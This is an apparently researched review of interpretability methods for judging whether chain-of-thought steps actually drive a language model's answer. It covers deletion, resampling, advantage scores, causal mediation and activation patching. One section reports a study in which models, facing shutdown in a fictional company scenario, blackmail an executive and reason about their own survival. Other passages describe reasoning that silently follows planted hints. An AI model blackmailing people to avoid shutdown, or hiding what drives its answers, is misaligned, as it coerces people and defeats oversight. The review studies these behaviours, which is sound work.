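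log P(yₜ) = Σ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ β_τt I(y_τ) + γₜ + uₜ

Here I(·) is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The second sum covers only output units before yₜ, γₜ is a constant, and uₜ represents other influences. Each α or β is an importance score for one earlier unit's effect on yₜ.

To estimate the scores, AttriCoT deletes each unit in turn and runs the model once over the remaining text. This is a forward pass: the model assigns probabilities to the existing words and writes nothing new. One pass covers all the later units, so the number of passes is proportional to the number of units, S + T, although the number of pairs grows with its square. (In practice, the method averages the log probability over the words in a unit so that long sentences don't dominate.)

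With single deletions and no penalty on large scores, the equations fit exactly, and each score is the drop in log probability when that unit is deleted. These scores therefore don't detect backup. Suppose a later sentence has a log probability of −1 if either of two earlier sentences is present, and −6 if both are missing. Single deletions give each earlier sentence a score of 0. If we add a trial that deletes both, the best-fitting linear equation gives each a score of 2.5. This divides the credit reasonably but wrongly predicts a drop when only one is missing.

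Wei and colleagues tried adding as many trials as there are units, each deleting a random pair of units. A text of 100 units has 4,950 possible pairs, so 100 extra trials would leave most backup pairs untested. The extra trials improved the results by about 1% or less.

To evaluate the rankings, the researchers deleted the units that each method ranked highest, up to a fifth of the preceding text, and measured how far the log probability of later units fell. On GSM8K with one Llama-based model, AttriCoT's result was 231, compared with 196 for the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* and 136 for the best ranking they got by prompting a language model. AttriCoT came first in nearly every other comparison, but the evaluation uses deletion, the same operation that produces AttriCoT's scores.

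### From necessity rates to redundant routes

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a simpler method that works on models available only through a paid interface. They delete one sentence, give the model the question and the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer again. A model's necessity rate is the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer. Its sufficiency rate is the share of steps that recover the answer when the model sees only that step and the question. They tested sixteen models, mainly on short film reviews to classify as positive or negative (SST-2) and on GSM8K. Five of them show the range:

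| Model | SST-2 necessity | SST-2 sufficiency | GSM8K necessity | GSM8K sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when it has low necessity and does not improve accuracy. To the objection that its steps might substitute for one another, they reply that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step disrupts at most one of them, so the necessity rate should be at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1%, they infer at least 1,000 routes. They reject redundancy as an explanation because having that many routes for judging a film review would be absurd.

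This inference is wrong for two reasons. If the rate can be at most 1/k, then a rate of 0.001 means k is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000. More importantly, disrupting a route doesn't necessarily change the answer. The bit-count argument has two complete routes, so its necessity rate is 0, not one half. A rate of 0.001 could arise if 999 of every 1,000 equally long solutions had two routes each and the other had one route with no spare steps.

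The same mistake affects their estimate of about three routes for MiniMax-M2.5, which had a necessity rate of 37% on film reviews. If deleting a step changes the answer, every available route must have gone through that step. The routes were therefore not independent, so a necessity rate can't be converted into a number of routes.

The second route also doesn't have to appear in the written reasoning. The deletion prompt repeats the film review, so a model that can judge the review directly can reach its answer without any of the sentences it wrote. GPT-5.4's result is good evidence that it didn't need any particular sentence, but much weaker evidence about whether those sentences influenced its original answer.

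The high rates have a different problem. Film reviews have only two possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would match its earlier answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini, given the review and a single step, matched its earlier answer in only 1.6% of trials. Most likely, many of its replies were blank or unreadable and were scored as changed answers. If so, its 88% necessity rate is not the sign of "genuine reasoning" that Basu and Chakraborty take it to be. They had already found one such fault in their program for reading answers. Correcting it lowered Claude Opus's necessity rate on a set of news articles from 73% to 3.5%.

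### Silent rederivation and unnatural text

In Yu and colleagues' method, the model writes out its continuation, so they can check whether it rederives the deleted step. If the model must answer immediately, it may work out the missing step without writing it. Nikankin and colleagues filter out problems that the model can solve entirely without written steps, but it may still be able to do a single multiplication that way in the remaining problems. A deletion test will then count that multiplication as removable even if the model originally used the written result.

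Kimi-K2.5's results on GSM8K seem to show rederivation on a larger scale. When Basu and Chakraborty asked it for the answer alone, it was right 2% of the time, and when it wrote out its reasoning, it was right 96% of the time. But it recovered its answer from the question and a single step in 91% of trials. Most steps in a solution don't contain the final answer, so it probably solved the problem again. That would also explain why deleting a step almost never mattered. Basu and Chakraborty concede that their estimates are biased if a model notices a gap and compensates for it. They reply that shuffling the sentences gave consistent results, but shuffling removes no content for the model to replace.

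An edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, and the model's response to it may then reveal little about its normal reasoning. Attainability limits this problem, but when Nikankin and colleagues raised the attainability threshold from 0.8 to 0.99, the cores grew because some steps stayed in only to make the text look natural.

Altering the numbers in a sentence keeps its length and wording but can turn it into nonsense. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples of a decorative step, a check of a trigonometric identity, the alteration turned correct algebra into a string of false equations, and the model's confidence in its answer hardly changed. The model may never have used the check, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, or it may have detected the errors and discounted the altered version.

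Deletion and alteration can also give opposite results for the same step. Step 1 of the bit-count argument says that the number has five hexadecimal digits. Deleting this sentence will probably have no effect, because the model can count the digits in the question. If the sentence says "seven" instead, a model that trusts it will get 27 bits. The results differ because deletion tests whether the model needs the sentence, while alteration tests whether the model will follow it. TTS mixes the two tests, because Zhao and colleagues delete sentences that contain no numbers and alter the others.

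An altered step can also support a different answer, much as negating a premise adds evidence against the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the reasoning for everyday questions. One question asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works, and the original reasoning says that bookstores sell both books and periodicals. GPT-5 changed "bookstores" to "train stations", another of the answer options. If the model then chooses the train station, the change in its answer reflects both the loss of a reason for "bookstore" and a new reason for "train station".

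## Resampling the reasoning from a given step

An edited solution may be unlike anything the model would write, so researchers can let the model write the alternative itself. They cut a solution off just before a step, have the model continue from there many times, and record the final answers. They then do the same from just after the step. If the two sets of answers differ, the step changed which answers the model was likely to reach.

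Bogdan and colleagues developed this approach in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They generated 100 rollouts for every sentence, up to the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. Moderate difficulty matters because resampling cannot show that a step changes the answer if the model gives the same answer every time.

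### Three scores for a sentence

As in earlier work, the researchers measure forced-answer importance by interrupting the model after each sentence, adding "Therefore, the final answer is", and collecting 100 answers. A sentence's score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers collected just before and just after it.

The other two scores let the model finish its reasoning. Let S be the original sentence, T the sentence the model writes in its place when it resumes from just before S, and D(p ‖ q) the divergence:

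- Resampling importance = D( p(answer | T) ‖ p(answer | S) )
- Counterfactual importance = D( p(answer | T, where T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

The second formula needs its extra condition because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those rollouts provide little evidence about what would happen without that sentence. To filter them out, the researchers convert each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. T counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences.

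This filter is crude because sentences that differ only in a number tend to have similar representations. It could treat "that makes nineteen bits" and "that makes twenty bits" as the same sentence and discard the alternative that matters most.

Calculations had the highest average forced-answer importance. But plans and expressions of doubt (including backtracking) had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model showed the same pattern.

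The reversal makes sense because the two scores measure effects at different times. A plan gives the model nothing new to answer with, so it barely changes a forced answer. A calculation does give the model something new, but a model that already has a plan will usually do the calculation anyway. If we cut a solution off just before a multiplication, most rollouts will still include it. The low counterfactual scores for calculations therefore do not show that the model could do without them.

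### The recorded bit-count solution

The bit-count solution shows how much the two approaches can differ on a single sentence. The model reaches its first answer, twenty bits, in sentence 8. Sentence 12 is a plan to check that answer, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero that might affect the count. The chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, even though sentence 12 mentions the leading zero that the model had overlooked.

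In sentence 13, the model proposes calculating the decimal value and finding how many bits it requires. The chance of a correct answer then jumps, and no other sentence in the solution has higher counterfactual importance. The jump doesn't appear when the model is forced to answer at that point, presumably because the only answer it has written so far is twenty.

As the first section described, the model then gets nineteen from the decimal value and flags the conflict with twenty. In sentence 66 it raises the possibility that leading zeros don't count, but in sentence 71 it still hasn't settled on an answer. The rollouts don't all give nineteen until after sentence 73.

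Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to wrong answers. One of those three began by writing the first digit as 0110, and it failed even though this shows the leading zero and is how the digit route in the tidy argument starts. One of the two successful replacements proposed converting the number to decimal first. This is the same plan as sentence 13 in different words, so it is the kind of replacement the filter should remove.

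In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar warn that a reader who judges importance by eye will often miss the sentences with the largest effects. Here a reader might well choose sentence 12 or sentence 66, since both mention the zero. But Bogdan and Macar overstate the effect of sentence 13 when they write that it determines the content of everything after it, because the model could still have made an arithmetic error in the conversion or settled the discrepancy in favour of twenty.

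Resampling can also show how one sentence affects another. To measure the effect of S on a later sentence, Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a sentence similar to the later one appears in rollouts that keep S and in rollouts that replace S with a different sentence. In one incorrect solution they analyze, the model counted how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. The remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a step-by-step recheck by 0.32. A later proposal to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place raised the probability of a sentence like the final answer by 0.41. The model's mistake was in the units place, where it had counted 48 instead of 49, so this check helped it finish without correcting the error.

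Wei and colleagues, whose AttriCoT method deletes sentences instead, object that resampling takes a lot of compute and does not attribute one sentence to another. Their second objection is wrong to overlook these pairwise scores, although the scores describe similar sentences in new rollouts rather than the exact sentence in the original. The compute required is a real obstacle. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a solution of average length needs about 14,400 rollouts, each of which can run to thousands of tokens. AttriCoT needs one pass over the existing text for each unit.

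### Content that comes back

A rollout may begin with a different sentence and return to the original idea later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how hard an idea is to remove. They resample from the original sentence's position and look for the closest match anywhere in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample from the match's position and look again. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before the new text no longer contains a close enough match.

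They then define a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which uses the same formula as counterfactual importance but includes only rollouts in which nothing similar to S appears at the original position or later.

They applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which a company's AI system reads the staff's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the system at five o'clock. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. The researchers took 20 of these blackmail responses from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

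Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. The ordinary counterfactual score, which does not allow for reappearance, had shown little difference between kinds of sentence.

Macar and colleagues do not treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a model's internal states may differ from what it writes. The motive could also come from the prompt, which instructs the model to analyse what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. That instruction remains however many times the researchers remove a sentence about survival from the reasoning.

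The stricter score also has a selection problem. Suppose we apply it to sentence 13 and keep only the rollouts that never convert 66666 to decimal. In some of these, the model will have answered twenty and stopped. In others, it will have accounted for the leading zero immediately and had no need to convert anything. The remaining rollouts differ in more than the missing conversion, so their answers don't show the effect of removing it alone.

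*Thought Branches* also tests whether it matters who writes a replacement. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Some were handwritten, some came from other solutions, and some came from sampling the model at that exact point until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. The model's own sentences changed the rate of blackmail far more, in some cases eliminating it, while the rest had effects close to zero. The immediate effects on the reasoning were less one-sided:

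| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | MATH: no effect | MATH: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In mathematics, models ignored the handwritten sentences less often than they ignored their own. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their results give good reason to distrust handwritten edits to a model's reasoning about what to do, but less reason to distrust such edits to its mathematics.

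A third experiment used informal reasoning about whether to interview a job candidate. The researchers grouped similar sentences from thousands of solutions and measured how much, on average, writing a sentence from each group changed the probability of "yes". For one résumé, noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised that probability by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. It would still have ranked near the top in a simple correlation between sentences and answers, since a "no" followed it 99% of the time.

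### Advantage

The job-interview measure is a signed difference in probability rather than a divergence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this difference their definition of importance and take its name, advantage, from reinforcement learning. Let V(s) be the probability that a rollout from the text s ends in a chosen answer, and Q(s, a) the same probability after adding the step a. Then

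A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the solution reached. Du and colleagues mostly use the latter and call the result self-advantage. If 30 of 50 rollouts started just before a step reach the solution's answer, and 45 of 50 started just after it do, the step's estimated self-advantage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

They prefer this to divergence because divergence doesn't show whether an answer became more or less likely. If "twenty" is the only other answer, the divergence is 1.2 bits whether the probability of "nineteen" rises from 0.2 to 0.8 or falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Divergence also counts shifts in probability between irrelevant answers. For example, if "twenty" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and "twenty-one" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the divergence is 1.29 bits even though "nineteen" stays at 0.3.

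Reporting accuracy as well easily fixes the lack of direction. Bogdan and colleagues plot accuracy for two of their solutions because it is more intuitive. Whether the other answers are irrelevant depends on what the researcher is asking. A researcher who wants to know how a model came to abandon "twenty" needs to see the probability of "twenty" fall, even if the probability of "nineteen" has not yet risen.

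### Finding the jumps

Du and colleagues used three Qwen3 models and 30 problems from each of six mathematics collections, with 10 solutions per problem. They generated 50 rollouts at every step. In the main setting, the models did not use their extended thinking mode.

Fifty rollouts are too few to judge a single step. Comparing 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more when the probability is near one half. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. When a solution has hundreds of steps, testing each one separately also produces many false alarms.

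Du and colleagues therefore treat the probability as a line that stays level for a while and then jumps. A changepoint algorithm divides the solution into level stretches, penalizing each additional stretch to avoid fitting noise. A stretch of 25 steps pools 1,250 rollouts, which makes much smaller jumps detectable. They call a step consequential if its jump has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 in either direction and the algorithm can assign the jump to that step alone.

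A check of the method used half the rollouts to find consequential steps and the other half to test them. Between 97% and 99% of these steps were confirmed, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps selected by testing each one separately.

Only about 1.8% of steps were consequential for the smallest model in the main setting, and about 0.5% when it used its thinking mode. Hard problems were more likely to produce at least one such step. In correct solutions without thinking mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks were most often consequential. Doubt also scored high in *Thought Anchors*, but self-checks scored fairly low.

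Similar sentences can have very different effects. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup," and its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. Much later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This check uncovered a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. (Language models that tried to pick out consequential steps from the text did poorly, a result that a later section examines.)

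The level-line assumption fails when a solution changes direction gradually. In simulations where the probability climbed evenly over five steps, the method credited a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that 4% to 13% of real solutions contain such a climb, most often in thinking mode. Ten steps that each add 0.05 can also raise an answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.8 without any of them meeting the threshold for a consequential step.

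A hint's effect can be spread over many sentences of the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected forty solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added the opening sentences of each solution to a prompt without the hint and resampled from there. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Typically no single sentence accounted for the bias, so a search for one load-bearing step would have found little.

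### Moral judgments with and without a cue

Du and colleagues also tested advantage on an informal task. In posts from the Scruples dataset, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 100 posts where most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and had the smallest Qwen3 model judge each one in thinking mode. They then repeated the test with a one-sentence cue that an expert considered the writer blameless.

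Adding the cue reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, and raised the share that excused the author from 37% to 95%. Consequential steps also became less common in cases where the model had excused the author without the cue, so changed verdicts don't fully explain the drop.

The experiment shows that the cue usually settled the verdict before the model wrote anything. Du and colleagues conclude that each step in such a response adds nothing new, which is true if "new" means a change in the likely verdict. The model might adopt the expert's verdict and write reasons that play no part in it, or the cue might reliably lead the model to find reasons that then produce the verdict. Either way, every rollout would reach the same answer and every step would have an advantage near zero. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to change the reasons,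 for example by replacing them with reasons for the opposite verdict.

### Required but predictable steps

Du and colleagues point out that the same ambiguity arises in formal reasoning. For example, a model evaluating the logical expression "(true or false) and (not false)" might work out that the first part is true, then that the second part is true, and conclude that the whole is true. If the model gets this right in every rollout, the probability of the correct answer is 1 throughout. Working out the first part then has zero advantage, even though it is logically required and a substantially different step there might have led to a wrong answer.

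Du and colleagues reply that zero advantage is correct in such cases because the step adds no predictive value, even if the solution's structure requires it. They also say that advantage is most informative on problems at the edge of a model's abilities, where the outcome is uncertain.

The reply is right about what advantage measures. Someone who knows how the model behaves can predict its answer before the first step and has no reason to change that prediction after reading the later steps. But that person is assuming that the model will write those steps. In the first section's terms, advantage concerns the confidence of an observer who knows the model well. It does not show whether the argument needs the step or whether the model used it.

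A formula that Du and colleagues prove shows how predictability hides necessity. Let π be the probability that the model writes step a at this point, and let Q′ be the average chance of the chosen answer when it writes something else. Before the step, the chance of the answer is a weighted average:

V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′.

Subtracting this from Q gives A = (1 − π)(Q − Q′). The difference Q − Q′ is what they call the leave-one-out advantage, and it is close to what counterfactual importance tries to capture. So

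leave-one-out advantage = A / (1 − π).

Suppose a model writes a certain step 98% of the time, always succeeds with it, and succeeds only 20% of the time without it. Then V = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984. The advantage is 0.016, well below the 0.1 threshold for a consequential step, while the leave-one-out advantage is 0.8. Because A cannot exceed 1 − π, no step that the model writes at least 90% of the time can exceed the threshold, however much depends on it.

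Leave-one-out advantage seems the better measure of necessity, but it is hard to estimate. When π is 0.98, only about two of every 100 rollouts contain an alternative to the step, so collecting fifty alternatives takes about 2,500 rollouts. Du and colleagues make this criticism of counterfactual importance, and Bogdan and colleagues concede that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than ten different replacements. If the model always writes the step, there are no alternatives to sample and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Advantage avoids this problem only because it doesn't measure what would happen without the step. Du and colleagues did not test the leave-one-out version, partly because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same.

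They seem to overlook the distinction when they interpret another of their results. With thinking mode on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point from the first step on, up from 24% with it off. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began its response. But a rollout from the first step includes all the reasoning that follows, so a high probability there may only mean that the reasoning reliably works. In the deletion experiments of the previous section, Kimi-K2.5 nearly always solved grade-school problems with written reasoning and hardly ever without it, so its chance of success was high before the first step even though it had not yet solved the problems.

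Resampling also misses a step when another method would have given the same answer. The student who converts 66666 to decimal would otherwise have counted digits and still answered nineteen. Rollouts from just before the conversion would all end in nineteen, so the conversion's advantage and counterfactual importance would both be zero. But the conversion produced her answer, and Halpern's definition counts it as a cause.

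Forcing the model to answer without further reasoning can reveal some load-bearing steps that resampling misses. If a model can't evaluate a long logical expression without writing out the parts, forcing an answer before and after the decisive part will give different answers, even though full rollouts from both points give the same one. This works best for the last part the model needs. For example, if the expression is true when exactly one of its two halves is true, working out the first half doesn't make a forced guess more accurate.

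## Causal mediation through a stated step

The student who converted to decimal would otherwise have counted digits, so deletion and resampling both miss the conversion, but altering it changes her answer. If someone replaces her figure of 419,430 with 91,750, the decimal value of hexadecimal 16666, she compares the new figure with the powers of two and writes "seventeen". She doesn't start counting digits, because she still has a figure to work with.

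Causal mediation analysis relies on swaps like this one. It divides a cause's effect on an outcome into a part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it. In written reasoning, the cause is the question, the mediator is a step or the whole chain of thought, and the outcome is the answer.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease.

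- The total effect is the difference in recovery between giving the drug and withholding it, with patients taking aspirin as they normally would.
- The controlled direct effect is the difference the drug makes when everyone takes the same fixed dose of aspirin.
- The natural direct effect is the difference the drug makes when each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the difference in recovery when nobody gets the drug, but each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken with it.

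There is no controlled indirect effect, because no fixed dose of aspirin can switch off the drug's direct action.

Now let x and x′ be two versions of a question, and let m and m′ be the steps a model writes in response to each. A researcher can put either step after either question. Suppose the model then gives the correct answer to x with these probabilities:

| | Step m | Step m′ |
|---|---|---|
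| Question x | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Question x′ | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Starting from x′ and m′, the effects are:

- Total effect: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90
- Natural direct effect: 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30
- Natural indirect effect: 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.85, which is 0.05 less than the total effect of 0.90. The difference is an interaction, because the step m adds 0.60 to the probability when the question is x but only 0.55 when it is x′. Starting from x and m instead would give a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect effect of 0.60, which add up to 0.95, or 0.05 more than the total. Pearl proves that the total always equals the indirect effect measured from one starting point plus the direct effect measured from the other, here 0.55 + 0.35. The controlled direct effect is 0.35 with the step fixed at m and 0.30 with it fixed at m′.

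The next table compares this example with three other models. All four nearly always give the answer after x and m, and hardly ever after x′ and m′, so their ordinary transcripts would look alike.

| What produces the answer | (x, m) | (x, m′) | (x′, m) | (x′, m′) | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the step | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Only the question | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
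| Either one | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both together | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the step appears alongside the answer but doesn't affect it. In the last two rows, the effects depend on the starting point. When either the question or the step is enough to produce the answer, both effects are 0.90 measured from x′ but zero measured from x, where changing one still leaves the other to produce the answer. When the model needs both, the effects are zero from x′ and 0.90 from x. A researcher who measures from only one starting point can therefore miss redundant support or joint dependence.

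An indirect effect can also be zero for a step that the argument needs. If the question changes from 66666 to 16666, step 2 of the bit-count argument stays the same, since both numbers have five digits and each digit corresponds to four bits. Swapping one version of the step for the other therefore doesn't change the answer. Mediation analysis detects only the effect of differences in the step between the two questions.

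### What the estimates assume

Nobody can observe a patient with and without the drug at the same time, so estimating natural effects requires assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four from Pearl's work. Three require the researcher to have adjusted for the common causes of treatment and outcome, of mediator and outcome, and of treatment and mediator. The fourth is that, among patients who are alike in everything the researcher has adjusted for, how a patient would do on a given treatment and aspirin dose is independent of how much aspirin the patient would have taken on the other treatment. No ordinary experiment can check this, because the assumption involves what one patient would do under two incompatible treatments.

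Much of the difficulty goes away with language models, because a researcher can run the same model on both questions, save both texts and combine them. If the model always picks its most probable next word, each combination has a single outcome.

According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), natural effects generally can't be worked out from data if the treatment also changes a third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. When the mediator is one step in a longer chain, earlier steps can be such variables. For example, changing a number in the question changes the decimal conversion in step 4, which affects step 5 and may also affect the answer in other ways. A researcher studying a model can write in either version of step 4, but has to specify which. Otherwise it is unclear whether the "direct" effect that bypasses step 5 includes the path through step 4.

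### Whole chains as mediators

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to chains of thought in twelve language models. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4 changed "Vulcan" to "Neptune", which reverses the answer, and wrote reasoning for the new question. The indirect effect is the fall in accuracy when the new reasoning follows the original question. The direct effect is the fall when the original reasoning follows the new question. The table gives both effects in percentage points for two large models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

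| Model | StrategyQA direct | StrategyQA indirect | GSM8K direct | GSM8K indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.1 | 15.3 | 1.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4 | 22.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 21.0 |

Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated the swapped-in steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones, which explains its low indirect effect in mathematics. It could recover because it still had the original question. Their indirect effect is measured with that question unchanged, so it is low whenever the question alone is enough to reach the answer, even if the model normally relies on its steps.

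They also found that the indirect effect shrank as problems needed more steps. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step ones, and they conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful. But accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value, and longer problems are usually harder, so some of the decline may come from lower starting accuracy.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the same analysis for hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The researchers selected chains that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and placed them after the same question without the hint. The change in the probability of the hinted answer is the hint's indirect effect. The professor hint's indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Direct effects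 were generally larger when the hint gave the answer in the question's metadata, and indirect effects were larger when black squares marked the answer.

So a chain can carry a hint's influence without stating it. Macar and colleagues estimated much the same effect a few sentences at a time by transplanting hinted reasoning, as described in the previous section. One weakness is that a language model decided which chains mentioned the hint. Its error rates on a hand-checked sample imply that about one in eight of the chains it labeled as not mentioning the hint did mention it.

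### Replacing the activations at a step

Researchers can also change what a model has computed from a text without changing the text. A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called activations, which the model uses when processing later tokens. In activation patching, a researcher saves activations from one run and uses them to replace the corresponding ones in another. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) treats this as causal mediation analysis, with the patched activations as the mediator, and describes the result as a natural indirect effect.

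Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave a model problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They patched in activations from a problem with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. It often did when they patched the written solution, especially near its end, but patching the problem statement had little effect. They conclude that the model works out its answer as it writes.

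They also report a strong "recency bias", in which each result depends mainly on the lines just before it. Their method contributes to this because the model could change only one target token while the rest of the solution stayed fixed. An early step that works by changing the later text therefore couldn't affect the final digit. But when the target was the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", patching the earlier line "B = 5" changed it.

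Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, let the model continue freely and predicted where each patch should lead. Their problems contain made-up facts of the form "The r of X is Y", in which X and Y are nonsense words, and a question that links two to six of these facts. The model writes each intermediate name before its answer. The test of a step has four stages:

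1. Change one fact in the prompt so that the step yields a different name, and run the model on the altered problem.
2. Save the activations where the model writes the new name.
3. Run the original problem and write those activations over the ones at the original name.
4. Let the model finish, and count the step as load-bearing only if the answer is the one that follows from the new name.

A patch that merely confuses the model will seldom produce the predicted answer, so this is stricter than looking for any change. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the results were:

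| Intervention | Runs that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patching a random position (control) | 11.3% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% |

Patching after the model had given its answer never changed the answer. On matched items, 111 steps passed only the text-editing test and 14 passed only the patching test. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often steps are load-bearing, by 11.4 percentage points overall and 20 on the shortest problems.

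That conclusion assumes that patching is the more accurate test, which is doubtful. The patch replaces activations at a single layer, so later tokens can still pick up the original name from the layers below. Even the positive control, which patches the fact behind the step, reaches only 83%, less than text editing. Some steps that failed the patching test may therefore have been load-bearing. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane distrust text editing partly because the model may reread the edited line, but a step that the model rereads and uses contributes to the inference.

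Their weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, passed the patching test on 68% of steps in two-step problems but only 30% in six-step problems. They infer that its steps become decorative as chains get longer. However, its text-editing score was always 9 to 19 points higher than its patching score, or roughly 77% or more for two steps and below 50% for six. So even when the new name was written in the text, the model usually did not give the predicted answer on the longest problems. It may have used the altered step and then made a mistake later. It also solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format, compared with 224 for Qwen3-4B.

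Load-bearing steps are also unusually easy to find in the lookup task. Each step supplies a name that the next one needs, the nonsense words prevent the model from already knowing the answer, and the required format rules out digressions and other ways of reaching the answer. In ordinary mathematical solutions, Nikankin and colleagues found that changing a single step rarely mattered, even when they replaced its activations with an average from other contexts. They attribute this to redundancy.

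Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, got a very different result for Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA. They patched the whole chain of thought with activations from a run without one, and measured the fall, *a*, in the log probability of a reference answer. They then patched the same number of random positions elsewhere and measured the fall, *b*. Their score is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), or zero if *a* is no larger than *b* or both are tiny. Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer. It may have answered from general knowledge, but Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that patching the chain at a later layer also has no effect if the model has already copied what it needs from the chain to other positions.

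*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched activations from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one, using 32 word problems. This improved the model's predictions, while patching in random activations did not. The result suggests that the chain-of-thought activations contain useful information, but not that the model needs it.

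### Attention between sentences

One method in *Thought Anchors* estimates how much each sentence affects each later one. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, so Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and run the model over the rest of the existing solution. For each later token, they measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities with and without the block. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence.

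The wording of the solution stays the same, so the blocked sentence can't influence a later one by changing the text in between. The score therefore estimates a direct effect, whereas resampling measures the total effect. The estimate still includes some indirect effect, because blocking also removes the sentence's influence on the activations of the sentences in between, which later sentences draw on.

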